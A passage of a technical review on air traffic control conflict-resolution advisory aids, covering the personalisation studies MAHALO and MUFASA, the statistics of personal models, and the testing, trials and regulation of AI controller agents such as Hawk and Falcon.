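MAHALO, a later European project, put personal and group advisories in front of working controllers. Westin and colleagues report that 34 controllers took part in Italy and Sweden, and that they analysed 32 after finding errors in the data for two. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give the total as 35 in their abstract and 36 in their main text. (The training data also suggest 36, since they contained 1,296 solutions and each controller solved 36 conflicts.)

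The 36 conflicts were six scenarios repeated six times. In each one, two aircraft at the same level were heading for the same point. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised software that handled the routine work and proposed a heading whenever it found a conflict. Its advisories came from three sources:

- **Personal:** The researchers had planned to train a network for each controller, but there was too little data for the networks to learn reliably. They instead looked for patterns in the controller's six solutions to the same conflict and wrote the personal model by hand.
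- **Group:** A network learned from the pooled solutions, which were numerous enough. The Italian version used 720 solutions and the Swedish version all 1,296.
- **Optimised:** An algorithm steered each aircraft as if other traffic repelled it and its destination attracted it. A learning program adjusted how much separation the algorithm aimed for and how early it acted, to avoid losses of separation with as little detour as possible. It used no controllers' solutions.

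The researchers also varied the explanation. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the highest level added text giving the intended miss distance. Each controller worked through every combination in two of the six scenarios, one with tracks at an angle of 68° and one at 134°.

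| Country and angle | Highest agreement ratings | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised | Controllers changed the miss distance by 0.5 NM on average for optimised advisories, 1.6 for personal and 1.5 for group |
| Italy, 134° | No overall difference | More explanation raised agreement with group advisories and lowered it with the other two |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised | Controllers responded faster to personal advisories than to group ones |
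| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group | Controllers changed the miss distance most for optimised advisories |

In the first Italian case, controllers even rated the optimised advisories as more like their own solutions than the advisories meant to copy them. This result is better evidence about the quality of the copies than about the controllers. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that six solutions were a weak basis for a personal model, because most controllers varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left. A better personal model might have received higher ratings.

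The optimised advisories also differed between the countries. The Italian ones had target miss distances of 6.6 and 7.7 NM and came early, while the Swedish ones had targets of 10.7 and 10.5 NM and came later than most personal advisories. Because the algorithm had different options in each country, "optimised" meant different things, and we can't tell whether Italian and Swedish controllers really had different preferences.

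Controllers clearly agreed more with personal advisories than with group ones in only one of four cases. Cocchioni and colleagues nevertheless advise that basing advisories on the group's preferences brings no added benefit. That seems too strong, because in the second Swedish case the group advisories did about as well as the personal ones and better than the optimised ones.

### Separation margins and explanations

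MAHALO's most useful finding for designers is about how much room controllers like to leave between aircraft. Westin and colleagues compared each controller's average miss distance in the first session with the distance that the optimised advisory aimed for. They then split the controllers into two halves, one closer to the advisory's distance and one farther from it.

The closer half generally responded better. In the second Italian case, with the full explanation, their median change to the miss distance was zero, while the other half changed it by 2.6 NM. In the second Swedish case the changes were 1.1 and 3.2 NM.

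Seven measures, four cases and three levels of explanation give 84 comparisons, and about four would reach the usual level of significance by chance. Eleven did, and ten of those favoured the closer half, so the pattern is probably real, but any single result could be due to chance. In the first Italian case, with the least explanation, the farther half agreed with the advisories more than the closer half did.

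Explanations did not make controllers more willing to accept advisories overall. If anything, the data suggested slightly lower acceptance. The researchers suggest that a controller who sees the intended miss distance can compare it with their own preference. A controller who likes to leave 7 NM may accept a heading line but object on learning that the aid is aiming for 10.5 NM. An explanation that reveals this disagreement is useful because it lets the controller make an informed choice, but a team that judged explanations by acceptance alone would remove it.

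### How much data a personal model needs

MAHALO's learned personal models failed because they had too little data. A team can use partial pooling, a statistical method, to combine a controller's own decisions with the larger set of decisions from other controllers, giving the personal data more weight as they accumulate.

Take the miss distance that a controller usually aims for. Let T be the spread (standard deviation) of this usual distance between controllers, and S the spread of one controller's own distances from one conflict to the next. After n recorded conflicts, the controller's own average should get the weight

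w = T² / (T² + S²/n)

and the group average gets the rest, 1 − w. If controllers differ a lot, T is large and the personal average counts for more. If the controller varies a lot, S is large and it counts for less.

Suppose T is 1 NM, S is 2 NM, the group average is 8 NM, and one controller's first four conflicts average 10 NM. The weight is 1 / (1 + 4/4) = 0.5, so the best estimate of the controller's usual distance is 9 NM. If the controller's average is still 10 NM after 36 conflicts, the weight is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 9.8 NM.

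The table shows the typical error in estimating a controller's usual distance, on the assumption that the team already knows the group average well.

| Conflicts recorded | Weight on personal average | Error, personal average only | Error, group average only | Error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 NM | 1.0 NM | 0.9 NM |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 NM | 1.0 NM | 0.7 NM |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 NM | 1.0 NM | 0.6 NM |
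| 36 | 0.9 | 0.3 NM | 1.0 NM | 0.3 NM |

With fewer than four conflicts, the group average is a better guide to this controller than the controller's own average. With six, as in MAHALO's hand-made models, the controller's own average is only slightly better. The values of T and S are invented, but if the real values are similar, it isn't surprising that the personal advisories were not clearly better.

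Even a perfect estimate of a controller's habit has limited value if the controller varies. On any given day, the distance the controller wants will typically differ by 2 NM from their own average and by √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 NM, from the group average. The best possible personal model would therefore bring advisories only about 11% closer to what the controller wants that day.

The team should repeat this calculation for each habit, because the answers may differ. Guleria and colleagues' two controllers left almost the same average separation but usually moved different aircraft. For those two, a group model would be good enough for the separation, but the choice of aircraft would need a personal model. Controllers may also have some idea of how consistent they are. Among the Swedish participants, those who called themselves consistent tended to be so (correlation 0.49).

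The formula also assumes that controllers cluster around one group average. In MAHALO, their separation margins tended to form two clusters. If half of a unit aims for 6 NM and the other half for 10 NM, an average of 8 NM fits neither group, and pulling a new controller's estimate towards it makes the estimate worse. It would be better to work out which cluster the controller belongs to. With S at 2 NM, the average margin over four conflicts has a typical error of 1 NM, so a controller from the 6 NM cluster would average more than 8 NM only about 2% of the time. Modelling a few shared styles may therefore be more practical than modelling each controller separately.

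### Why averaging can be dangerous

Blending two miss distances produces, at worst, a distance that nobody likes, but blending two turns can cause a collision. In the worked encounter, suppose one controller would turn aircraft A right by 15°, which gives a miss distance of 9.8 NM. Another would turn it left by 25°, which gives 8.9 NM. (The left turn breaks the illustrative rule against crossing ahead, but a model that learned from recorded decisions might not know that.)

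Counting right as positive, the average turn is (15 − 25) / 2 = −5°, or 5° to the left. The aircraft would then pass 0.5 NM apart. If A didn't turn, they would pass 2.8 NM apart, so the average of two safe turns is worse than no turn. Averaging the miss distances instead would hide the problem, because the result of about 9.4 NM is large but doesn't show which aircraft goes first.

Voting on each part of the solution separately can fail too. Imagine five controllers:

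| Controllers | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Turn A right | A passes behind B |
| Two | Turn B left | B passes behind A |
| One | Turn A left | A passes ahead of B |

Three of the five controllers move A, and three turn an aircraft left. A model that combined the most popular aircraft with the most popular direction would turn A left, ahead of B, although four of the five controllers would have sent one aircraft behind the other.

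A model can avoid this problem by first choosing one kind of solution, then averaging only among solutions of that kind. Right turns of 10° and 15° by aircraft A average to 12.5°, which is safe because every turn between them also works. MAHALO's group network mostly avoided the problem by picking from a list of labelled solutions, such as "turn aircraft A right by 11 to 15 degrees", instead of calculating an average heading. A personal model also needs to choose before averaging, since many of the Swedish participants turned aircraft left in some runs and right in others.

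### Copying controllers or improving on them

The argument for personal models is that controllers can recognise a familiar solution quickly. In MUFASA, controllers saved about a second per advisory, and in one of the four MAHALO cases they responded faster to personal advisories than to group ones. In busy traffic, a controller who often has to rework advisories may stop reading them. Often there is also no agreed best solution for a model to copy instead, because the shortest detour may need more monitoring.

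But a model that copies a controller also copies their faults. One of Guleria and colleagues' two controllers took aircraft much farther off track than the other but achieved almost the same separation. An aid fitted to that controller would keep recommending the longer detours, and the controller would probably accept them readily because they would look right. Westin warns that a conforming aid can win acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs, and calls for designers to consider the ethics of this.

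Shift handovers raise a more practical objection. Westin and colleagues (2015) point out that standard procedures help controllers to understand each other's traffic when one takes over from another, and that personal aids could make this harder. Suppose a controller has turned AEU666 to pass behind BAW123 and goes off duty before clearing BAW123 to climb. The replacement usually solves such conflicts by assigning flight levels. If the aid switches to the replacement's model at once, it may propose turning AEU666 back and holding BAW123 at 320, undoing a plan that was working. The aid should keep to the existing plan until that conflict is resolved and apply the replacement's preferences only to new ones.

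Personal models also go out of date. Trainees who used the more detailed display tended to give more speed instructions, though three people accounted for most of the difference. If that effect is real, a model of how a controller works with one display may be wrong once the unit installs another. Westin raises this as a general problem for personalised aids.

In their follow-up to MUFASA, Westin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the aid starts by copying the controller and gradually moves towards better solutions as trust grows. This might work, but controllers would have learned to trust the aid because it behaved like them, and that reason would no longer hold if it changed without their knowledge. The aid should at least mark an advisory that departs from the controller's usual method and explain why it is better. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend such explanations, but the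 MAHALO experiment doesn't show whether they would help, because its explanations gave the intended miss distance and not the reason for preferring it.

### Shared prohibitions with personal preferences

A team can keep many of the benefits of both approaches by building the aid in layers. The first layer contains the hard constraints that apply to everyone in the unit, which are the separation minimum, ensured separation and the unit's prohibitions. The second sets a shared order of techniques for each kind of conflict. The third uses personal settings, such as how much room to leave or which of two similar aircraft to move, to select from the remaining solutions.

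In the worked encounter, the rule against crossing ahead removes the 25° left turn for every controller, even one who habitually makes it. The 5° right turn fails the test for ensured separation, which leaves the 10° and 15° right turns, with miss distances of 7.5 and 9.8 NM. A controller who prefers at least 7 NM gets the 10° turn, and one who prefers at least 9 NM gets the 15° turn. A controller who would accept 5 NM also gets the 10° turn, because a personal setting can't override the shared layers.

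This design needs little data on each controller. A separation margin is one number, which a controller could set directly and the aid could later correct from recorded decisions through partial pooling. At a handover, the new controller would get a plan that follows the same prohibitions and mostly uses the same techniques. The main drawback is that the aid will sometimes go against a controller's strong habit, such as always solving a certain conflict with level changes when the unit's order of preference puts turns first.

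MUFASA, van Rooijen's experiments and MAHALO did not test an optimised aid with adjustable settings. Westin and colleagues suggest this design for future research and name the separation margin as the most promising setting. Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend optimising first, then adjusting to the individual where feasible. MAHALO's results on separation margins give this approach some support, but they come from an aid that could not be adjusted and whose advisories happened to match some controllers better than others.

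The weakest assumption is that controllers all forbid the same manoeuvres. Kirwan and Flynn, whose work Westin reviews, found that controllers refuse to use some workable solutions, including turning one aircraft in front of another. Yet four of the 14 Swedish participants consistently turned the first aircraft in front of the second, and the experienced controllers among them did not all agree about doing so. The simulator may have encouraged this manoeuvre, since participants couldn't use flight levels, the display marked the safe headings, and participants often turned the second aircraft as well. Even so, a team shouldn't assume that controllers share a rule because it appears on a published list.

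When controllers disagree about a prohibition, the unit can make it a personal setting. The aid would then never propose a turn ahead to a controller who refuses to make one, but could still propose it to colleagues. This is safe as long as personal settings can only add to the shared restrictions. The stricter controller will have fewer options, so the aid will more often report that it has nothing to propose.

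## Testing the aid and trying it in operation

A programmer can find a wrongly encoded prohibition at a desk in minutes, while controllers might take months to find it in live traffic, where it could put aircraft at risk in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to run the quickest tests first and bring in working controllers last.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each prohibition at its boundary | Rules that the programmer encoded wrongly | Rules that nobody recorded |
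| Combinations of rules | Sound rules that together leave no option, or a bad one | Situations that nobody thought to construct |
| Simulated traffic | How often known kinds of fault occur | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Expert grading | Poor technique and missing rules | Rare faults |
| Live data without authority | Faulty data, unusual traffic and slow software | How controllers would react to the advice |
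| Advisories to working controllers | Effects on workload, attention and decisions | Rare faults and slow changes in skill |

### Each prohibition at its boundary

A boundary test uses pairs of cases that differ slightly, one on each side of the point where a rule begins to apply. In the worked encounter, the rule forbids aircraft A to turn left across the front of B. A left turn of 20° is a good test of this prohibition because it passes 6.5 NM from B, so only the prohibition can exclude it. A left turn of 15° is a worse test because it passes only 4.2 NM from B, and the separate check on the 5 NM minimum would reject it even if the prohibition failed.

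The rule applies if the aircraft would pass within 5 NM of each other without a turn, and this condition needs its own pair of test cases. If B starts 33.1 NM south of A instead of 36 NM, they would pass 4.9 NM apart, and the aid should exclude the turn ahead. If B starts 32.8 NM south, they would pass 5.1 NM apart and there is no conflict to resolve. The team should also move B back and forth across this threshold, as small radar errors would, to check that the rule doesn't switch on and off at every update.

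Exceptions to a rule have boundaries too. The rule does not apply if A is 1,000 feet above B and will stay there. It should apply if A is cleared to descend through B's level, even if the two aircraft are still 1,000 feet apart when the aid makes its proposal.

These tests can't find a rule that is missing from the software. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, describe an aid that ranked possible levels without accounting for the rule, known to every controller, that eastbound aircraft use odd levels and westbound aircraft even ones.

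### Combinations of rules

Twenty rules make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Software can generate test cases for all of them, but the team should start with combinations of rules that restrict the same aircraft at the same time.

In one possible test, an eastbound aircraft at level 350 is in conflict with a second aircraft. Other traffic blocks levels 330 and 370 and a turn behind the second aircraft, and the unit forbids a turn ahead of it. Level 340 is free but is normally for westbound aircraft. US controllers can use such a level if they get approval first, so the right output may be "340, with approval". An aid that ignored the direction rule would propose 340 without mentioning approval, and one that treated the rule as absolute would find no solution. Controllers should write down the answer they expect before the test, or developers may accept whatever the software produces.

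Personal settings increase the number of combinations to test. If the settings can only select among permitted manoeuvres, the team can test the shared rules with each setting at its extremes instead of testing the aid separately for every controller.

### How much a clean run proves

Simulated traffic exposes the aid to situations that nobody designed to test a particular rule. The team can count rule violations over many runs, but a count of zero is weaker evidence of compliance than it appears to be.

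If p is the chance of a violation in one run, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N. After N clean runs, we can reject with 95% confidence any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N when N is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Highest violation rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
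| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a violation rate of 0.1% may be too high. If each run represents half an hour in one sector, and the sector is open for 16 hours a day, that rate would mean nearly 12 violations a year. To support a claim that the rate is ten times lower, the team would need 30,000 runs without a violation.

A single violation raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the team would need about 4,700 runs to support a bound of 0.1% again. If developers fix the fault, the software is a new version, so strictly speaking the count restarts from zero.

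The calculation also requires the runs to be independent and representative of real traffic. Running 30 exercises 100 times each, with small changes in wind, does not give 3,000 independent runs. If the aid handles each exercise almost the same way each time, the evidence about a new exercise is closer to what 30 runs would provide, so the violation rate could still be nearly 10%.

The simulator has to be accurate as well. Carvell and colleagues checked theirs by replaying clearances that trainees had given on the NATS training college's simulators. The average differences between the original and replayed flight paths were at most 0.26 NM laterally and under 40 feet vertically. For each aircraft, the researchers accepted differences of up to 2.5 NM and 500 feet, which instructors thought unlikely to change the conflicts in the exercises. At least 92% of aircraft met this standard in each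 of three exercises, and they examined the others by hand.

That seems good enough for an exam, but it compares one simulator with another, not with real aircraft. It is also too coarse for some boundary cases. The 5° right turn in the worked encounter has only 0.2 NM to spare, so an error of average size could change whether it passes.

### Grading by instructors

Instructors can notice a bad habit that no programmer has written a test for. Carvell and colleagues based their framework, Machine Basic Training, on a five-month course that all new NATS trainees take. They held fifteen workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what software should have to master from the course. The framework grades software on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but not on radio communication or human factors such as resilience after a mistake.

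Developers can practise on about 30 exercises of increasing difficulty but never see the ones used in the exam. In the exam, an instructor watches three half-hour runs and writes a report on each, with grades on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then considers the reports as a whole and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor may overlook a small, isolated error but is likely to fail a candidate who repeats one.

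Such judgements are only useful if instructors broadly agree. To test this, the researchers replayed 19 scenarios, some controlled by trainees and some by software, and at least seven instructors graded each one independently. The average correlation between instructors' grades (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This was far higher than when the researchers shuffled the grades at random. Instructors agreed as closely on the software as on the trainees.

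With a correlation of 0.59, a grade still depends a good deal on which instructor gives it. By a standard formula, the average grade from seven such instructors would have a reliability of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for a single instructor. A team choosing between two close versions of an aid should therefore use several graders.

Hawk, the rule-based agent, took the exam twice, and Falcon, which searches for plans with an optimiser, took it once:

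| Exam | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The written comments were more useful to Hawk's developers than the grades. In January, the assessor noted that three aircraft had missed their agreed exit levels and that Hawk's plans did not always account for the wider traffic. The developers gave exit levels higher priority and had Hawk identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level. Falcon had passed coordination from the start because its developers had made the exit conditions a constraint.

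The test conditions can also affect the result. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview on the trade body's site, Richard Cannon of NATS says that one agent had to plan less far ahead to keep up with the exam in real time. It then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blames a lack of processing power rather than the agent's method. He may be right, but testers should grade the version that runs in real time because controllers would receive its advice.

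### Faults that a count of losses misses

Counting only losses of separation would have missed the safety faults that instructors found in both agents, including seven in Hawk's three half-hour runs. If one such fault in a hundred led to a loss, because a pilot was slow or the radio failed at the wrong moment, seven faults would produce no loss 93% of the time. Counting the faults would give developers about a hundred times as many events to learn from and show them which clearance to correct.

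Software can do much of this counting by applying the test for ensured separation after every clearance. But an agent could score well by keeping every aircraft at its own level and ignoring the exit levels. The team should therefore report the count alongside measures of exits and delay, and still have instructors watch a sample. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop numerical measures by letting agents pursue them and asking experts to judge how the agents behave.

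### Live data without authority

In a shadow-mode trial, the aid receives live data but nobody acts on its output. Such a trial can expose late or missing data, unusual pilot requests and software that is too slow for busy traffic. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* describes a European project that ran a shadow-mode trial, several real-time simulations with controllers, and a fast-time simulation, which needs no human participants.

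Project Bluebird, the partnership behind Hawk and Falcon, planned a shadow-mode trial for 2026. Karp and Iannotta explain in Aerospace America that an agent would receive real-time data and send its instructions only to simulated aircraft. Data would flow one way, so nothing the agent did could reach the operations room. The researchers would then compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers at Swanwick, the centre that handles most of the traffic over England and Wales.

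Comparing the agent with the real controller is difficult because the simulated and real traffic diverge once the two give different instructions. For example, the agent might turn AEU666 while the controller stops BAW123's climb. If the researchers let the simulation continue, the result depends on how well it predicts winds and climb rates. If they keep resetting it to the real traffic, they never see the consequences of the agent's instructions. The agent's plan can also differ from the controller's without being worse, so instructors could grade both plans without knowing which came from the software.

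In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the sector above it. The controllers then commented on the agent's work. Some of their comments were about the simulation itself, such as a sector having the wrong shape. The Alan Turing Institute, one of the project's partners, called the results "promising".

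It is not clear whether the 2026 live trial has taken place. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), a March update on the project, reports two awards but no live trial. An August article in Stuff by a researcher on the project doesn't mention one either. The "live trial" Cannon refers to in his interview is the training-college exam. The project's technology has had one practical use, in autumn 2025, when NATS used a platform derived from it to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026).

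### The FAA's experiment with twelve controllers

Hah and colleagues tested advisories with 12 working controllers in simulated traffic. When a controller opened a menu to change an aircraft's level or heading, the aid showed ranked solutions. Pairs of controllers worked two sectors of the Kansas City centre. Each pair had a radar controller, who mainly deals with immediate conflicts, and a radar associate, who helps with planning and coordination. They worked without the aid, with it on the associate's screen only, and with it on both screens. During each 50-minute run, traffic rose to 150% of the sector's alert level.

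All the participants called the aid useful, although one thought that neither position needed it. They rated the number of unacceptable solutions at −1.25 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5. Many of their complaints were about levels for the wrong direction of flight. In one recorded case, a controller had to reject the top-ranked level and find another, which took about 20 seconds longer than accepting a suitable one would have.

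Controllers also objected to solutions that turned aircraft in front of crossing traffic. Hah and colleagues accept that these solutions may have been valid, but suggest that controllers were uncomfortable because they may predict an aircraft's position along its track less accurately than its sideways position. The aid's own predictions had the same weakness. A turn in front of traffic depends heavily on timing, so this reason belongs in the rule record, where the team can test it.

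The evidence for a safety benefit is weak. The summary of the study says that controllers had fewer short-term conflict alerts with the aid, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). There were 12 losses of separation, of which controllers caused eight:

| Condition | Losses caused by controllers |
|---|---|
| No aid | 4 |
| Aid on the associate's screen | 3 |
| Aid on both screens | 1 |

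If the aid made no difference, there would be about a one in four chance of at least four of the eight losses occurring without it. The other losses were, or may have been, caused by the simulation or its pilots.

In one of the 12 losses of separation, a controller had cleared one aircraft to level 390 and then cleared another to climb from 380 to 400. A boundary test that checked only the final levels would have passed this clearance, because they were 1,000 feet apart. But the second aircraft had to climb through 390. It climbed only about 250 feet a minute, and the two came within 5 NM of each other as it passed 391. The simulated climb may have been unrealistically slow, but separation still depended on the climb rate.

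Workload ratings were about the same with and without the aid. Over the three days, they fell faster with the aid, and the researchers think they would eventually have dropped below the ratings without it, which is possible but untested. All the participants said they had too little training. Even the runs without the aid included several tools that were new to them, so the experiment did not compare the aid with the controllers' normal equipment.

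### When to advise and in what order

In November 2002, EUROCONTROL tested how early an aid should offer solutions and how it should sort them. Ten controllers, six of them still active, took part. EUROCONTROL's *COnflict Resolution Assistant* (2003) describes three designs:

- **User-driven:** The aid calculated and displayed solutions only when the controller asked for them.
- **Collaborative:** The aid calculated solutions by itself and indicated that they were available, and the controller chose whether to look.
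- **Automatic:** The aid displayed its best solution and carried it out at a set time unless the controller rejected it.

The researchers gave controllers 5, 10 or 15 minutes' notice of each conflict. The aid listed solutions in a fixed order by type in some exercises and by calculated quality in others. The length of notice clearly affected how well controllers thought they and the aid cooperated (p = 0.003). They preferred 10 or 15 minutes, which gave more support for planning. They also preferred the fixed order in the user-driven design and the quality ranking in the collaborative one.

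Seven of the ten controllers chose the collaborative design, three chose the user-driven one, and none chose the automatic one. But their ratings of cooperation after each exercise did not differ significantly between the designs. EUROCONTROL suggests several reasons for this, including bias among the experimenters and politically motivated preferences among the controllers. The controllers also only watched prearranged traffic, with one conflict in each scenario, and could not act on it. Their preferences might have changed if they had been busy.

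The FAA's participants agreed less about timing. Some wanted advice only two to five minutes ahead, while others found the aid's 12-minute limit too short. The radar controller and the associate may need different limits, because one has to act soon and the other has time to plan.

### Acceptance, safety and agreement

Suppose an aid makes 100 proposals, of which 10 break a rule. One controller accepts the 90 good ones and rejects the 10 bad ones. Another accepts all 10 bad ones and 80 of the good ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but only the first is a reliable check on the aid.

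Acceptance also doesn't show that the controller agrees with a solution. Two of Westin and colleagues' Swedish participants accepted solutions they disagreed with, and a controller may do this because finding a better one would take too long. The MAHALO controllers' objections to unfamiliar margins suggest that a rejected proposal isn't necessarily unsafe.

The team can measure error detection, agreement and safety separately. In a simulator, it can include some advisories with known faults and count how many the controller catches. To measure agreement, it can ask controllers to choose a solution before they see the advisory. For safety, it can check whether the accepted clearances ensure separation and have instructors grade them, without telling the instructors which ones came from the aid.

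Comparisons between levels of automation need the same amount of traffic at each level. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, analysed a 2012 NASA simulation with four levels, from nearly current practice to nearly full automation. The researchers increased the traffic at each step, eventually doubling it, so that controllers would still have enough to do. This made the tests more demanding, but a difference in workload or conflicts between two levels could come from either the tools or the traffic.

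### ARGOS and other systems near operation

ARGOS is the planned control system of EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* presents it as an advance on current tools, which only detect conflicts. Santurbano said in a keynote presentation that the project aimed to propose conflict-free trajectories to controllers, and that such systems might later carry out some tasks themselves by sending instructions to aircraft over a data link. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that ARGOS was not yet in operation and used hand-written methods rather than recent AI techniques.

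Undated slides from Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre list the rules of an early experimental version. Its developers wanted to automate simple traffic between one and three in the morning. The software sent each aircraft straight to its exit point, climbed it as soon as possible or descended it as late as possible, and kept it inside the sector. Every solution had to be conflict-free.

The slides define "conflict free" with the figures "0 = 5, 1 = 5.5, 8 = 6.5", which appear to be distances in nautical miles for predictions zero, one and eight minutes ahead. If so, the developers required more room when the prediction was less certain. In the worked encounter, the closest approach is about four and a half minutes away, so the required distance would be roughly 6 NM if it rises steadily between the given points. The software would then reject the 5° right turn and accept the 10° one, without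 simulating a pilot responding late or a change in the wind. This margin is simple to encode, but it does not ensure separation if a plan still depends on a later instruction.

Maastricht also has to decide how much to leave to the controller. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* contrasts tools that speed up human decisions, built with extensive help from their users, with highly automated systems that people only monitor. Controllers might accept the same hard constraints in both, but a person who only monitors has less chance to notice a missing rule before it matters.

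The FAA has already put another kind of AI advice into limited use. Its SMART tool started work around Washington in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. FAA staff are supposed to review each suggestion before anyone acts on it. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) explains that the tool advises traffic managers on routes and schedules, while controllers remain responsible for separation. Its record will therefore provide little evidence of whether an aid can follow the rules of a controller who has four minutes to resolve a conflict. Its gradual introduction, one region at a time, would also suit a conflict aid.

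### Preparing evidence for a regulator

A good grade in Machine Basic Training would not authorise an aid for operational use. The exam covers only the practical objectives of a basic course, while human trainees also take written and oral exams and go on to further training. Carvell and colleagues intend to discuss more formal assurance with the regulator. According to the article in Stuff, Project Bluebird is developing a framework that regulators could use to judge whether an AI system meets its safety requirements.

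Software that acts alone could take much longer to approve than software that advises a controller. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous digital controller "would rightly take a very long time to regulate", so the project will also look at nearer-term uses, such as decision support. But advice can influence a busy controller, so having a human give the clearance is not enough to show that the aid is safe.

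Before the main tests, the team should agree with its regulator on what evidence will count and which later changes will need new approval. This matters most for learned models, because retraining can alter advice in situations unrelated to the new data. The evidence should identify the exact version of the software, the rule records and the training data. Controllers interviewed for the Stuff article wanted reasons for each recommendation, and the project's response includes having the agent show which aircraft it considered. That information would also help an investigator reconstruct a bad advisory.

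### Keeping the rules current

Once the aid is in use, rejected advisories are the easiest source of corrections, but only if the team plans in advance what to record. Hah and colleagues knew that controllers had opened the aid's menus more often than the ordinary menus. When they published, however, they had not yet been able to analyse whether controllers were carrying out the proposed solutions, devising their own or only looking for information. This was partly because the data came from two software systems and was hard to combine.

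Mercer and colleagues were more systematic. For each conflict, they collected every relevant action between the first and last alert and sorted the actions by type, such as a change of level or speed. They left out conflicts that nobody had acted on, unless separation was lost, because most were probably false alerts. An aid's log should likewise distinguish advisories that the controller rejected from those the controller changed, never opened or no longer needed.

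Most rejections should not change a rule immediately. The team can sort them by what the log and the controller's later explanation show:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The advisory broke a recorded prohibition | Stop that kind of advisory at once, then correct the software |
| Several controllers gave the same reason, and no record contains it | Draft a new rule or exception and test it with staged cases |
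| One controller regularly prefers another permitted solution | Offer a personal setting |
| The aid had the wrong facts, such as an old exit level | Correct the data and leave the rule alone |
| The controller's own solution broke a prohibition | Ask whether the rule lacks an exception or the controller made a mistake |
| The controller was busy and gave no reason | Keep the case, but do not change anything on its account |

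One case is enough to show a fault in a prohibition, because a prohibition should never fail within its conditions. A change to a shared preference needs more support, since one controller could otherwise reorder the list for everyone by repeatedly rejecting suggestions. Someone with authority over the rule's source must also approve the change. Instructors, for instance, can revise a technique they teach but not a rule set by law.

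Airspace changes can make a rule wrong even if nobody has rejected an advisory. Suppose the next sector starts accepting BAW123 at level 320 instead of 360. BAW123 no longer has to climb through AEU666's level at 330, so turning AEU666 behind it would only waste time. If the team updates the exit level but not the stored test cases, the aid may give the right answer and still fail a test, so controllers have to review the expected answers as well as the rules.

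If a facility directive changes, the team can use the source field in each rule record to find every rule that cites it, repeat the boundary tests for those rules and then run the combinations that include them. A change to the route structure or the separation minimum affects far more, and requires new simulated traffic and another round of grading. Clean runs from before such a change no longer count towards the 3,000, because they do not represent the traffic the aid will now handle.
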